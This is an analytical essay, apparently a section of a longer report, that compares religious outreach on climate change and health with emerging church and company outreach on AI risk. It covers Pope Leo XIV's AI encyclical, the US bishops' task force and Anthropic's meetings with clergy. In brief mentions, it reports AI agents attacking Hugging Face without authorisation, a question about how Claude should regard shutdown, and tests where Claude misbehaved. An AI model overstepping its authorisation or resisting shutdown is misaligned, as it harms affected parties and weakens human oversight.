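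Like climate change, advanced AI poses risks that people can't avoid by changing only their own behavior. A person who gives up chatbots is no safer from a pathogen that a stranger designs with one. Most people also can't check the technical evidence on either subject, so they have to decide whom to believe. Religious teaching on climate change is therefore a closer precedent for outreach on AI risk than diet classes or vaccination drives are. Its effects are harder to evaluate, though, because researchers have no clinic records to consult and have mostly measured opinions.

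Climate scientists broadly agree that human activity is warming the planet, but specialists do not broadly agree about the risks from AI. Democrats and Republicans had also disagreed about climate change for years by 2015, while their positions on AI are less fixed.

### An appeal to a divided public

In June 2015, Pope Francis released Laudato si', an encyclical (a letter in which a pope sets out teaching for the whole Church) that presented action on climate change as a moral duty. According to PBS's *Can Pope Francis Bridge the Political Divide over Climate Change?*, earlier popes had made similar appeals to little effect. John Paul II called repeatedly for an "ecological conversion", and Benedict XVI talked about the environment so much that some people called him the green pope.

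American opinion on climate change was already divided by party. PBS cites Pew figures in which 92% of liberal Democrats said there was solid evidence of global warming, while 56% of conservative Republicans said there was not. In the week of the encyclical's release, Religion News Service (2015) reported on another Pew survey, which found that Catholics were divided in much the same way. Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, cited research that found American Catholics were the most "pro-environment" of the major Christian groups. But the best predictor of a Catholic's views on the environment was their politics.

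A conservative Catholic who heard about the encyclical therefore faced a conflict between church and party, and could either change his mind about the climate or decide that the pope was wrong. Conservative politicians, who rarely criticise a pope in public, made the second choice easier by disputing what Francis had written. Right-leaning commentators stressed the uncertainties of climate science and questioned whether a pope was competent to discuss it.

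### The search for a "Francis effect"

Several American research groups collected survey data around the release of the 2015 encyclical to look for a "Francis effect", a rise in concern about climate change, especially among conservatives and conservative Catholics.

*Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) used national surveys with extra Catholic respondents to compare people who had heard of the 2015 encyclical with people who had not. Those who had heard of it were no more concerned about climate change overall, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*. But they were more divided, with liberals who had heard of it more concerned than other liberals and conservatives who had heard of it less concerned than other conservatives. Catholics' views on climate change remained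 closely tied to their politics.

Opinions of the pope followed the same pattern. Liberals who had heard of the encyclical thought him more credible on climate change than other liberals did, while conservatives who had heard of it thought him less credible than other conservatives did. Nan Li, the study's lead author, said the appeal "backfired with conservative Catholics and non-Catholics", Climate Home News reported. In Li's account, conservatives defended their existing beliefs by deciding that the pope was not credible.

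The comparison cannot show this, because people were not randomly assigned to hear about the encyclical. Those who follow politics closely were more likely to notice it, and they tend to hold more partisan views. Imagine 200 conservatives, half of whom follow politics closely. The close followers rate their concern about climate change at 2 out of 10, and the others rate theirs at 5. If 80 of the close followers and 40 of the others have heard of the encyclical, average concern is 3.0 among those who have heard of it and 4.25 among those who have not. The encyclical would seem to have reduced concern even though nobody had changed their mind. Adjusting statistically for interest in politics can reduce this problem but is unlikely to remove it.

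Li's explanation is more plausible for the pope's credibility than for concern about the climate. Conservatives who knew what Francis had written had just learned that he disagreed with them, which gave them a reason to find him less credible that other conservatives didn't have. But some of the difference may predate the encyclical, since politically active conservatives may already have distrusted Francis on other subjects.

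A second study from the Annenberg Public Policy Center gives some support to a Francis effect. Non-Catholics who knew about the encyclical were more likely than other non-Catholics to find the pope credible when he presented climate change as a moral question that concerns poor people. Among Catholics, awareness made no difference, perhaps because they already trusted the pope on the poor and their ratings could hardly rise. The centre calls its findings "small evidence", which seems right. Non-Catholics who pay attention to a papal letter may also have liked Francis to begin with, a weakness this comparison shares with the one by Li and colleagues.

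The second study concluded that the encyclical influenced views on climate change through the pope's credibility, but that order of events is hard to establish. A liberal who was already worried about the climate may find the pope credible because he agrees with her. Chu and colleagues' analysis of shared values in the vaccine experiment had a similar problem.

Other designs have different weaknesses. Interviewing the same people before and after an encyclical's release can show whether individuals changed, but it cannot separate the encyclical's effect from that of other events, such as Francis's visit to the United States in September 2015 and the negotiation of the Paris climate agreement that December. Researchers can also ask people whether the pope influenced them, but those who already agreed with him may say yes. An experiment that shows the pope's message to a random half of participants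 would isolate the message's effect. Like the vaccine experiments, though, it would miss the months of homilies, newspaper columns and family arguments that could strengthen or reverse that effect.

Laudato si' did not persuade most doubters. Francis wrote another document on the climate, Laudate Deum, in October 2023. Two months later, about half of American Catholics still did not share his views on climate change, according to surveys cited in Catholic News Agency's *America's Catholics weigh in on Pope Francis' climate change priorities* (2023). More might have disagreed without the encyclical, but these figures cannot show that.

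There is therefore suggestive evidence of backfire and only weak evidence of a large gain in concern. Most Americans learned about the encyclical through the news, often alongside a politician's reaction to it. Discussing it in a parish might have had a different effect, but someone there would have had to be willing to start the discussion.

### Clergy who agreed but kept quiet

Most American clergy rarely raised climate change. *Most Christian American religious leaders silently believe in climate change* (Syropoulos and Sparkman, 2025) draws on a nationally representative survey of 1,600 religious leaders, most of them Christian. According to The Daily Climate's *Most Christian leaders believe in climate change, but few talk about it*, nearly 90% accepted that humans contribute to climate change, as did more than 80% of evangelical or fundamentalist leaders. Yet half had never mentioned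 climate change to their congregations, and only a quarter had discussed it more than once or twice.

In a second survey, nearly 1,000 American Christians guessed that about half of their leaders denied any human influence on the climate. The real figure was about 10%, according to ScienceBlog.

Such a mistake can keep a whole church from discussing a subject even when most people in it privately agree. A pastor who accepts the science says nothing, so members assume he doubts it or that the subject is unwelcome in church. They don't raise it either, and their silence may then convince the pastor that nobody is interested or that a sermon would cause trouble.

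The survey evidence for this loop shows that members misjudged their leaders, but not that leaders stayed silent because they had misjudged their members. As with the COVID-19 vaccine, some pastors may have been right that a sermon would divide the church, and others may have thought that addressing the subject was not their job. Correcting members' beliefs alone would not make either group of pastors speak.

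Syropoulos and Sparkman then tested a correction. In a third survey, also of nearly 1,000 Christians, they told about half the participants that 90% of Christian leaders accept human-caused climate change. In a statement from Boston College, where he works, Sparkman says that those who were told this thought belief in climate change was more common in their church. They were also more likely to think that climate action fitted their church's values and that voting for a candidate who failed to act on the climate did not fit them.

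These experimental effects are real, but they concern what people think their church believes and values. The first effect follows almost directly from the information they had just read. Syropoulos and Sparkman go further in an article for general readers, *Research shows that a majority of Christian religious leaders accept the reality*, and write that churchgoers who learn about the agreement "report taking steps to reduce its effects". The changes Sparkman describes do not include any steps that people took. Someone can also believe that a vote is inconsistent with the church's values and still cast it.

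The 90% figure is also weaker than it sounds, because it includes everyone who accepts human influence "to some degree". According to the paper's summary, 60% of leaders think humans play a major role. A pastor who thinks humans play a minor role may see no need for new laws. Yet participants who learned what leaders thought about the causes of climate change drew conclusions about how a church member should vote. Outreach that relied on that inference would overstate the agreement the survey found among clergy.

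The date of the leaders' survey is also uncertain. Syropoulos and Sparkman date the data to 2023 and 2024, but ICPSR's *Climate change beliefs among Christian religious leaders and their congregations* (2025) lists 2019–2020. ICPSR's dates are probably right, because it is the archive that distributes the survey. The leaders may therefore have answered several years before churchgoers guessed their views, but that gap could explain a fivefold error only if clergy had changed their minds dramatically.

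In the second survey, people whose leader talked about climate change were more willing to discuss it with other members and attend climate events. This may be because a leader's example makes discussion easier, or because congregations already interested in the environment choose like-minded clergy or encourage them to speak.

Telling people about agreement among their own clergy may still have an advantage over an appeal from a pope. A conservative can dismiss Francis as a liberal who knows little about science, but it is harder to dismiss more than 80% of evangelical leaders on those grounds. Nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

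For AI risk, organisers would first have to ask clergy what they think and then report the results, even if they were inconvenient. Clergy might disagree with each other, or most might not have formed a view. Either way, there would be no hidden agreement to reveal, and if a pastor had no view, members who thought so would be right.

### Pope Leo on AI

Leo XIV, the first pope born in the United States, said within days of his election in 2025 that he considered AI the biggest challenge facing humanity. His first encyclical, Magnifica humanitas ("Magnificent Humanity"), is about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares Leo's work on AI with what Francis did for climate change.

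Leo signed the text on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Pope Leo XIII published *Rerum novarum*, an encyclical about the treatment of industrial workers. He presented it at the Vatican ten days later. In his address, published in the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he explained the encyclical's statement that AI "needs to be disarmed". He meant that people should stop using it as "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He compared AI with nuclear energy and said that any great technical power needs moral judgement and public control.

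In the encyclical, Leo warns that technology "detached from ethics and responsibility" will make life-and-death decisions "more rapid and impersonal", a passage quoted in the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Pope Leo XIV* (2026). He also fears that it will make force look like "an immediate and viable option", and he criticises the "culture of power" behind the race to develop AI.

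PBS reported that Leo asks governments for robust regulation and asks developers to work for the common good rather than for profit. His requests to believers are more general. In the address he asked people to "stay awake", listen to one another and help build a fairer society. The American bishops quote his call to "build forms of cooperation". A Catholic who accepts all this still has to work out what to do next, whereas a man in the Tanzanian villages who accepted his pastor's advice could walk to a clinic.

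The dangers Leo described in his address only partly overlap with the large-scale risks that worry AI specialists. He spoke of autonomous weapons that are "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". This is a loss of human control, but not the kind that occurs when a system has learned the wrong aim. He also spoke of algorithms that use biased data to deny people healthcare or work, a harm that requires no further advance in AI. His warnings about domination, and his insistence on a future that is not just for "a privileged few", come close to the fear of concentrated power. A parish course based on the address would cover war, work and power well, but would need other material to explain why a developer might lose control of its own system.

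Leo also limited what he claimed to know. "We do not possess technical answers," he said, and added that the Church did not want to displace experts. Critics had challenged Francis's competence in climate science, and Leo's modesty leaves him less open to that criticism. But a pope who relies on experts has to choose which ones, and experts disagree about AI. Leo said he had listened to scientists, engineers, politicians, parents and teachers, and he thanked Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, for coming to the presentation.

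The Vatican also has a new commission on AI that brings together several of its departments. Cardinal Michael Czerny coordinates it. Its duties include watching for the dangers named in the encyclical and helping to protect people's rights.

### The American bishops' task force

The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) had taken up AI before Leo's encyclical. In June 2025 the bishops sent Congress a letter of ethical principles and policy recommendations, which they summarise in *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*. Shortly after the encyclical, the conference's president named its doctrine committee to coordinate work on AI, according to The Tablet's *Long Before Pope Leo’s Encyclical, Bishops Tackled AI Implementation* (2026).

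On 16 September 2026 the U.S. bishops' governing committee met representatives of technology firms and AI specialists, then created a Task Force on Preserving Human Dignity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence. USCCB's *U.S. Bishops’ Administrative Committee Establishes a Task Force on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the task force as a response to Leo's appeal. Bishop Oscar Cantú of San Jose, in Silicon Valley, chairs it. The bishops hoped such meetings with firms and specialists would help the Church contribute to "the moral foundation of AI models" and help companies prevent misuse and guarantee human oversight. After the committee's meeting, more than a dozen bishops went to Congress to ask for safety rules on AI and laws to protect children online.

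Cantú set out the task force's plans at the bishops' autumn meeting in Baltimore, as reported in Crux's *US Catholic bishops’ new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (2026). The task force will help lobby for "clear guardrails on the development and use of AI", monitor the effects on jobs and speak up for workers. It also hopes to collect and share good practice and materials on AI literacy. The bishops are particularly concerned about young people's use of AI, so the materials may focus more on using chatbots sensibly than on the risk of losing control of advanced systems.

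At the same meeting the bishops changed their investment guidelines, which other Catholic institutions also use. The conference will not invest in companies whose AI technologies "fail to safeguard the dignity of the human person". This could put some financial pressure on developers, but only if the bishops decide which products do not meet this standard.

Most of these plans involve bishops speaking to lawmakers and companies. This can affect policy without any parishioner learning about AI, and it avoids many of the steps at which health programmes lost people. It also gives parishioners little say, and Catholics who disagree may feel that the bishops are lobbying in their name. In a video, Cantú agreed with people who say that bishops "don't know much" about technology, but added that they were learning quickly. One of the task force's three academic consultants, the bioethicist Charles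 Camosy, says his contribution is mostly on healthcare.

It is too early to say whether the encyclical or the task force has changed any law. Flores (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*, reports that Catholic policy experts thought the encyclical was shaping discussions in Congress and could lead to rules on children's safety and workers' rights. These experts are well placed to hear such discussions but also have reason to see the pope's influence in them. By September, lawmakers also had other reasons to consider regulating AI. Christian (2026), in *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns*, notes that the bishops founded the task force just as several AI leaders were calling for slower development.

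### No measured effect on Catholic opinion

No published survey appears to have measured whether *Magnifica humanitas* changed what Catholics think about AI. The polls from 2026 measured other things or were conducted at the wrong time to detect such a change.

ACS Technologies (2026), a company that sells software to churches, surveyed 1,500 Americans in March and reported that many Catholics already shared Leo's view that AI should serve people rather than replace them. The survey came two months before the encyclical, so it cannot show the encyclical's effect. It could serve as a baseline if the company asked the same questions again, but only about 315 of the participants were Catholic. By a rough calculation, two surveys of that size would reliably detect only a change of about 11 percentage points or more, which is larger than one document is likely to cause.

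In an Economist/YouGov poll taken in the week after the presentation, the pope's net favourability was 54 points higher than President Donald Trump's (Scanlon, 2026, *Poll*). In a larger survey of 9,750 adults, 78% of Catholics viewed Leo favourably, down from 84% a year before (Catholic Culture, *Most US Catholics view Pope favorably*). The fall may have nothing to do with AI, since about half of Catholics also thought the president had been too critical of the pope, and their public quarrels could have changed people's opinions of both.

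These ratings suggest how conservatives might receive Leo's message. *Survey* (Hertzler-McCain, 2026) reports that 84% of Catholics who lean Democratic approved of him, compared with 72% of those who lean Republican. Most Catholics in both parties therefore view him favorably, but people can like a pope and still reject his views on a particular subject, as many conservative Catholics did with Francis on the climate. If the parties take opposite sides on regulating AI, Republican Catholics may again have to choose between the pope's position and their party's.

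Researchers can no longer interview Catholics from before the encyclical's release, but they could still test what parish sessions add to its effect. A diocese planning sessions on Magnifica humanitas could randomly choose which parishes held them first, then ask members of all its parishes what they understood about AI and how much they trusted the pope and their own priest.

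## Outreach to clergy by AI safety groups and AI companies

Charities and companies began approaching clergy about AI before Pope Leo published his encyclical. AI safety groups, which campaign to reduce the risks from advanced AI, mostly want clergy to speak to their congregations or to governments, while AI companies mostly want advice on how their products should behave. None of them appears to have published an evaluation of what clergy or congregations learned or did as a result.

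### A letter to President Trump

On 21 May 2025 two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent President Trump an open letter about AI. Rodriguez, who leads the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, had spoken at Trump's first inauguration. Moore, who also founded a public relations firm, had served on an evangelical board during Trump's first campaign. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that they supported AI tools that help cure diseases but opposed "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They agreed that America had to win the AI race, though not regardless of the consequences, and urged Trump to consider convening an ethical council.

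The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival and campaigns against that threat, helped to publicise the letter by sharing the text with journalists. FLI's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* reports that Moore launched the letter at a panel in Washington chaired by FLI's head of religious work. Neither Perrigo nor FLI reports who drafted the letter or whether FLI paid for any of the work.

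Two men wrote to one reader without involving any congregation, so the letter is poor evidence of what evangelicals in general thought about AI.

### Grants for religious projects

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also pays religious groups to work on AI. Its *Request for Proposals on religious projects*, which closed in February 2026, offered up to $1.5 million in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. The 16 funded projects include small-group sessions in American evangelical churches, briefings for Reform rabbis, a declaration by Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa, and a curriculum from Wheaton College to teach pastors about the dangers of AI companions.

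Every applicant had to propose "red lines", or uses of AI that should never be allowed. FLI let each group choose its own, but offered Moore and Rodriguez's sentence about uncontrollable machines as an example. Recipients may spend the money on organisers and publicity campaigns, but not on lobbying, as US law defines it, or on political candidates. FLI pays for one year at first and decides on further payments after seeing progress reports.

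These terms leave the religious groups a good deal of control, since they propose the projects and write the material. But FLI chose the winners, and it referred applicants to its position on AI so they could check how well they matched it. One grant will pay for an event to unite Catholics who already oppose "inhuman powerful AI". If many of the projects end in declarations against uncontrollable AI, their agreement will partly reflect whom FLI chose to fund, so it won't be a reliable measure of religious opinion.

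FLI gave priority to projects that could show an impact within a year, which may be too soon to tell whether the impact lasts. The South Carolina churches in the Faith, Activity and Nutrition programme lost about half their gains in the year after the telephone calls stopped. Progress reports also come from people who want their funding renewed, the incentive that Song and colleagues warned about. FLI's short descriptions of the 16 projects mention podcasts, conferences, courses and declarations, but no test of what anyone learns from them.

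One of the grants went to a network of around 350 churches in more than 120 countries to set red lines and try to guide global AI governance. FLI does not name the network, but the description fits the World Council of Churches. In February 2026, the Council held a panel on artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can do any task at least as well as a human expert. The grant is unlikely to have paid for the panel, because FLI planned to choose its grantees three months later. Nobody appears to have measured whether the panel changed what member churches teach or do.

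### Course materials for churches and mosques

The effort most like a congregational health programme comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, and AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies on ethics. *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (IST, 2025) describes a pilot year with non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. FLI is paying for it through an earlier grant programme.

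The organisers plan to give pastors, imams and religious teachers an introduction to AI and its safety problems, along with discussion guides, short videos and reading lists. Clergy can adapt the material before they teach it. The organisers also plan a website listing opportunities to comment on proposed rules or join public consultations. The pilot doesn't ask clergy to endorse a particular law.

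The organisers want to ground the material in religious values, which would be a deep adaptation in Resnicow's sense if they do more than add a verse to a secular lesson. Who writes the material will matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026) announces thirteen advisers but lists fifteen. Most are academics or have worked in technology. One is from an Islamic centre near Seattle, but none is listed as the pastor of a church. The committee advises the project and helps distribute the results, while the two organisations run it. Congregations' influence will depend on the clergy who work directly with the project team.

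It is also unclear how much help clergy will get once they have the materials. The launch announcement promises partnership and "trust-building", but does not specify any visits or calls after a course begins. Most of the churches that received little more than a box of Body and Soul materials never started peer counselling. An imam who receives a good discussion guide on AI may likewise never find time to use it.

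The Institute for Security and Technology's project page, *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, lists the project's goals and locations but no results. Neither the page nor the launch announcement describes a plan to test what members learn or to count how many comment on a rule.

The Institute for Ethics and the Common Good at Notre Dame, a Catholic university, has given rapid response grants for projects on faith and AI, including a video curriculum to help pastors guide their communities on using AI. Christian leaders may be less suspicious of money from a Christian university than from a secular campaign group. But because the curriculum focuses on using AI, it is less likely to cover how a developer could lose control of a system.

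### A coalition of faith leaders

The Alliance for Secure AI asks much less of clergy. According to International Business Times' *Shifting the Narrative*, Brendan Steinhauser runs the nonprofit, which launched in June 2025 to warn the public, policymakers and journalists about advanced AI. The group's *Faith Leaders for Secure AI* describes its coalition. This web page is apparently a draft, since it still has a placeholder for a newspaper quotation.

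Clergy can join the coalition as individuals, bring in their church or denomination, or just take the materials. These include a handbook with ideas for sermons and an eight-week study course for small groups. Members receive a five-minute monthly digest, and the Alliance scheduled a first online meeting for 23 June. It promises that members need not raise money, endorse a candidate or make a public statement.

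These light demands suit clergy who have no time for another programme, but they also make membership a weak sign of activity, because a pastor who signs up may never mention AI in church. The draft page describes the handbook as used across the country but gives no numbers for the handbook, the course or the coalition.

The Alliance tells clergy that the coalition is about human dignity and is "not a policy alignment". But the Alliance's own purpose is to make the public and policymakers more cautious about AI, and a list of supportive clergy could help with that even if not all of them agreed to a policy. The draft page does not name the Alliance's donors or explain whether members have a say in what the Alliance does in the coalition's name. Members can leave at any time, but this limits the risk of co-optation only if they find out about statements they dislike.

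Clergy may also want to discuss different AI risks than safety groups do. The coalition's founding voice is Michael Grayston, a pastor in Austin, Texas. In November 2025 he led a discussion of AI risks at his church that dealt with teenagers' growing use of AI companions, according to *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom*. Christian leaders have been especially worried about families and children. If a safety group gives pastors real control over the message, they may prefer to talk about chatbots rather than about losing control of advanced systems.

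### The Faith-AI Covenant

In spring 2026, representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met religious leaders in New York for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable. The organiser was the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva-based body founded in 2018 to engage religious leaders on problems such as extremism and human trafficking, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic and OpenAI sit down with religious leaders to seek ethical advice*. The alliance plans further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi.

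The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint organisations among the participants. It does not mention who paid. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who later went into British politics, is a key partner in the initiative. She said, "Regulation can't keep up with this," and that religious leaders have experience guiding people's morals. She hopes the meetings will eventually produce principles that companies will follow.

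Clergy can help write such principles, but Shields did not describe any way to enforce them. Agreement may also be hard to reach. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part, said that religious communities "see priorities differently". The broader the principles have to be to satisfy everyone, the more easily a company can claim to follow them already.

### Anthropic's meetings

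Anthropic has courted religious leaders more publicly than other AI companies. In late March 2026 it invited about 15 Christians to its San Francisco headquarters for two days to discuss its chatbot, Claude. The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026) reports that they came from churches, universities and business. The company later held a two-day seminar with Muslim, Jewish, Hindu, Confucian, Sikh and other leaders, according to Quartz.

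Anthropic asked its Christian guests how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or might harm themselves, and how it should regard being shut down. The group also discussed whether a chatbot could be a "child of God". Anthropic wrote in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* that it wanted to use such meetings to share its view of AI's risks and what to do about them, so the guests learned about the dangers partly from a company that sells the technology. The company did not ask them to preach about AI.

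The religious participants had several reasons to come. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic who teaches AI ethics, said he thought Anthropic's power was outgrowing "their in-house wisdom". Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest in Silicon Valley, wanted developers to build ethical thinking into AI systems. In the Berkman Klein Center's *Faith in Anthropic* (2026), the Jewish scholar D. Z. Kalman hopes that technologists will stop seeing religious wisdom as "niche and divisive".

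Greg Cootsona, the director of AI and Faith, wrote about the March meeting in the organization's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. Participants had agreed they could disclose what people said but not who said it. Cootsona recalls a member of Anthropic's team admitting, "We can't answer these big questions ourselves". He left impressed by the staff but unsure how much influence the guests would have, because decisions about AI are not made in any single room at the company. Green found that even participants were not always sure what should happen with their advice.

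Anthropic says only that the conversations "might inform" Claude's training and its constitution, the document that sets out the values the company wants Claude to have. It reports one experiment that came from a meeting with scholars of neuroscience and character, where they discussed how a mentor can help someone resist pressure to act wrongly. Researchers then gave Claude a tool for getting a short reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. Anthropic says Claude behaved badly much less often on several internal tests, but it gave no figures. It had not yet worked out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to get it.

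This is the only measured result from any of these meetings, and it concerns a chatbot's behaviour rather than what clergy or congregations learned. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told a writer for the Cosmos Institute that the company had not measured whether Claude leaves its users better able to think for themselves.

### The charge of moral cover

Critics suspect that companies consult clergy to look more ethical than they are. A reader commenting on the blog post *Looking for moral authority in all the wrong places* (2026) wrote that companies don't want AI to be moral but only want people to believe it is. Green said that some of Anthropic's Christian guests at first wondered whether the company was looking for political allies, because it was in a dispute with the Pentagon, and allies of President Trump had accused it of seeking regulations that would hurt smaller firms.

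Green rejects the charge of "ethics washing", or using a show of ethics to improve a reputation. "It's sincere, from what I can tell," he told Scientific American. He added that religious thinkers would quickly spot insincerity and that the company would struggle to recover from the backlash. All four participants who spoke to The Washington Post also thought Anthropic sincerely wanted outside views. In Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, who directs the Notre Dame institute and attended a meeting, said she was impressed by how rigorously staff engaged with religion.

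Unlike the critics, these witnesses saw the staff firsthand. But they had accepted the company's invitation, and people who thought the exercise was a sham might have declined. Sincere staff can also give a company moral cover without meaning to. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, suggests focusing less on executives' intentions and more on their actions and business incentives. By that standard, the best evidence against the charge would be a decision that Anthropic made because of religious advice and that cost it money, but the company has not reported one.

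Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for FLI, told the Associated Press that there was "some aspect of PR" to the companies' outreach, but also a moral obligation that they were recognising late, and earnest questioning by some of their staff. Boyd has a stake in this, because FLI wants clergy to oppose much of what the companies are building. Like the companies, FLI and the Alliance for Secure AI gain moral authority from clergy, and a sceptical church member could reasonably ask about them what Megan Basham asked about Francis Collins.

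Other critics think the meetings, even if sincere, distract from more important questions. Rumman Chowdhury, who was a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, called them "a distraction" at best. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objected that discussing how to build ethical AI presupposes that companies should build it. Remarks by Anthropic's Christopher Olah at the Vatican's presentation of the encyclical fit this objection. In the text Anthropic published, he describes a conviction the company found among religious and cultural leaders that "if this technology is coming, it must go well". A discussion based on that conviction leaves little room for people who would rather the technology did not come.

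Olah also called for outsiders who would be "earnest, thoughtful critics", but his own commitment to that may have had limits. According to *NYT* (Hale, 2026), a newsletter post about a New York Times report, Olah saw an advance copy of the encyclical and proposed withdrawing from the presentation because of its statements on machine consciousness. The pope did not give way, and Olah attended. If the account is right, the Church kept control of its teaching, but the company cared enough about that teaching to consider staying away.

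The anthropologist Webb Keane argues in Fortune that companies treat religion as a rule book from which they can extract moral principles. This approach suits traditions based on scripture, mainly Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but could distort faiths whose followers do not see them mainly as systems of ethics. Cootsona gives an example of the difficulty. Anthropic's guests heard that a Catholic had suggested Claude tell a despairing user that they are a child of God, while a Buddhist had pointed to the teaching that people have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to combine the two, and Cootsona wondered how that could be done.

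### AI in the pulpit without outside help

Some religious bodies took positions on AI before the companies approached them. The Southern Baptist Convention, America's largest Protestant denomination, passed a 2023 resolution urging members to help shape new technologies instead of reacting after the damage was done. The Latter-day Saints' handbook allows AI as an aid to learning and teaching but not as a replacement for divine inspiration.

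News in September 2026 gave clergy and Christian writers another reason to discuss the risks from advanced AI. *AI takeover*, an article in the British newspaper Evangelicals Now, reports that a leading Anthropic researcher had put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. In July, a large group of AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI development platform, without authorisation. Christians were starting to respond to the warnings.

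The next day Russell Moore (2026), in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, asked why nobody cares that the heads of the most influential AI companies agree that their systems are almost beyond human control. Moore, the Baptist ethicist who appeared with Collins in the 2021 vaccine webinar, is not the Moore who signed the letter to Trump. His title separates whether listeners like a speaker from whether the speaker is right, two questions that the vaccine campaign often treated as one. The warning he discusses comes from people his readers may already dislike, while Collins's evangelical audiences heard advice from a fellow believer.

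Clergy also discuss AI among themselves. *Closed-door meetings and chatbot sermons* (Pho, 2026) reports that leading pastors, rabbis and ministers in San Francisco met at a university on 29 October to talk about it with no journalists present.

Joseph Hutchinson, 74, is the pastor of a Baptist church with about 150 members in Orangeburg, South Carolina. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026) reports that members' questions prompted him to preach a sermon linking AI to the Book of Revelation, the New Testament book best known for its prophecies about the end of the world. "AI wants to be God," he told the congregation. In about 50 years of preaching, he had not heard as much anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy.

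Organisers of health programmes often struggled to interest congregations, so a church whose pastor already preaches about AI is a promising audience. But the evidence here is one pastor whom a journalist chose to interview, which is too little to tell how common such sermons are. The pastor, Hutchinson, also said that when people hear predictions of doom, they conclude that "the preacher must have been right, and the Bible must be right". A scientist's warning about AI may therefore strengthen belief in the prophecy without teaching anyone how a developer could lose control of a system.

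An end-times reading could also affect whether people act. Someone who believes God has already determined the outcome may see no point in writing to a regulator, while another believer may write because they feel a duty to resist evil until the end. Nobody appears to have tested which response is more common when the subject is AI.

Safety groups sometimes use similar language. FLI's request for proposals criticises "the race to create AI gods", and its president, Max Tegmark, warned at the Vatican in 2024 against pursuing a "digital god". This language gives believers a religious reason to object to such projects, since many traditions condemn idolatry. But members of a church like Hutchinson's might hear it as confirmation that prophecy is coming true, which is not the message FLI needs to convey about the technology.

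## What carries over to public understanding of AI risk

No published study has tested what congregations learn from outreach on AI, so organisers have to plan from the results of outreach on diet, vaccines and climate change. Those efforts differed in who spoke, what the speakers asked of their listeners and how researchers measured the result.

| Case | Messenger | Request | Outside support | Outcome measured | Result |
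|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body and Soul, original trial | Pastors and fellow members | Eat more fruit and vegetables | Training and continuing help | Diet, self-reported | Improved |
| Body and Soul, later churches | Pastors and fellow members | Eat more fruit and vegetables | Materials or one meeting | Diet, self-reported | Little or no clear gain |
| South Carolina churches, second trial | Pastors and church committees | Eat better and exercise | Training and a year of calls | Church activities; members' habits, self-reported | Churches did much more; fewer members were inactive; diet hardly differed |
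| New York blood-pressure classes | Trained fellow members | Change habits and take medication | Training for the teachers | Measured blood pressure | Modest fall in systolic pressure |
| Tanzanian circumcision seminars | Local church leaders | Have a free operation nearby | Seminar and fortnightly meetings | Clinic records | Large but uncertain rise |
| Tanzanian family planning seminars | Local church leaders | Use contraception | Seminar and follow-up meetings | Clinic records | Smaller rise |
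| Calls to Pakistani imams | A researcher | Tell worshippers to wear masks | One call | What imams told an undercover caller | More imams required masks |
| Pakistani mosque announcements | Imams | Keep apart and avoid gatherings | Persuasion by local activists | Work and precautions, self-reported | Men worked outside the home slightly less; mask use did not change |
| American vaccine video | A scientist of the viewers' faith | Get vaccinated | None | Trust and stated intention | Trust rose; intention hardly did |
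| Polio vaccination in Kaduna, Nigeria | Religious and traditional leaders | Accept vaccine drops | Free clinics and other help | Number of refusing households | Large fall, but no comparison area |
| Encyclical on climate change | The pope, mostly through the news | Support action on the climate | None studied | Opinions | No clear rise in concern |

### What the successes had in common

The successful programmes most often asked for an action people could take at once. In Tanzania the operation was free and close by, and in Pakistan an imam only had to tell the next caller to wear a mask. Programmes that required repeated effort, such as changing a diet or continuing with contraception, achieved less. But convenience does not persuade people who don't want to act. COVID-19 vaccines were free in the United States, yet a fellow Christian's recommendation barely changed whether unvaccinated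 people intended to get one.

Talking to leaders individually also looks useful. The Tanzanian team met church leaders every two weeks, local activists won over imams before the mosque announcements, and a single telephone conversation changed what other imams told a stranger days later. The encyclical and the vaccine video, by contrast, reached most people through a screen or a newspaper. The comparison is loose because the video was meant to change ordinary believers rather than leaders, as the telephone call was.

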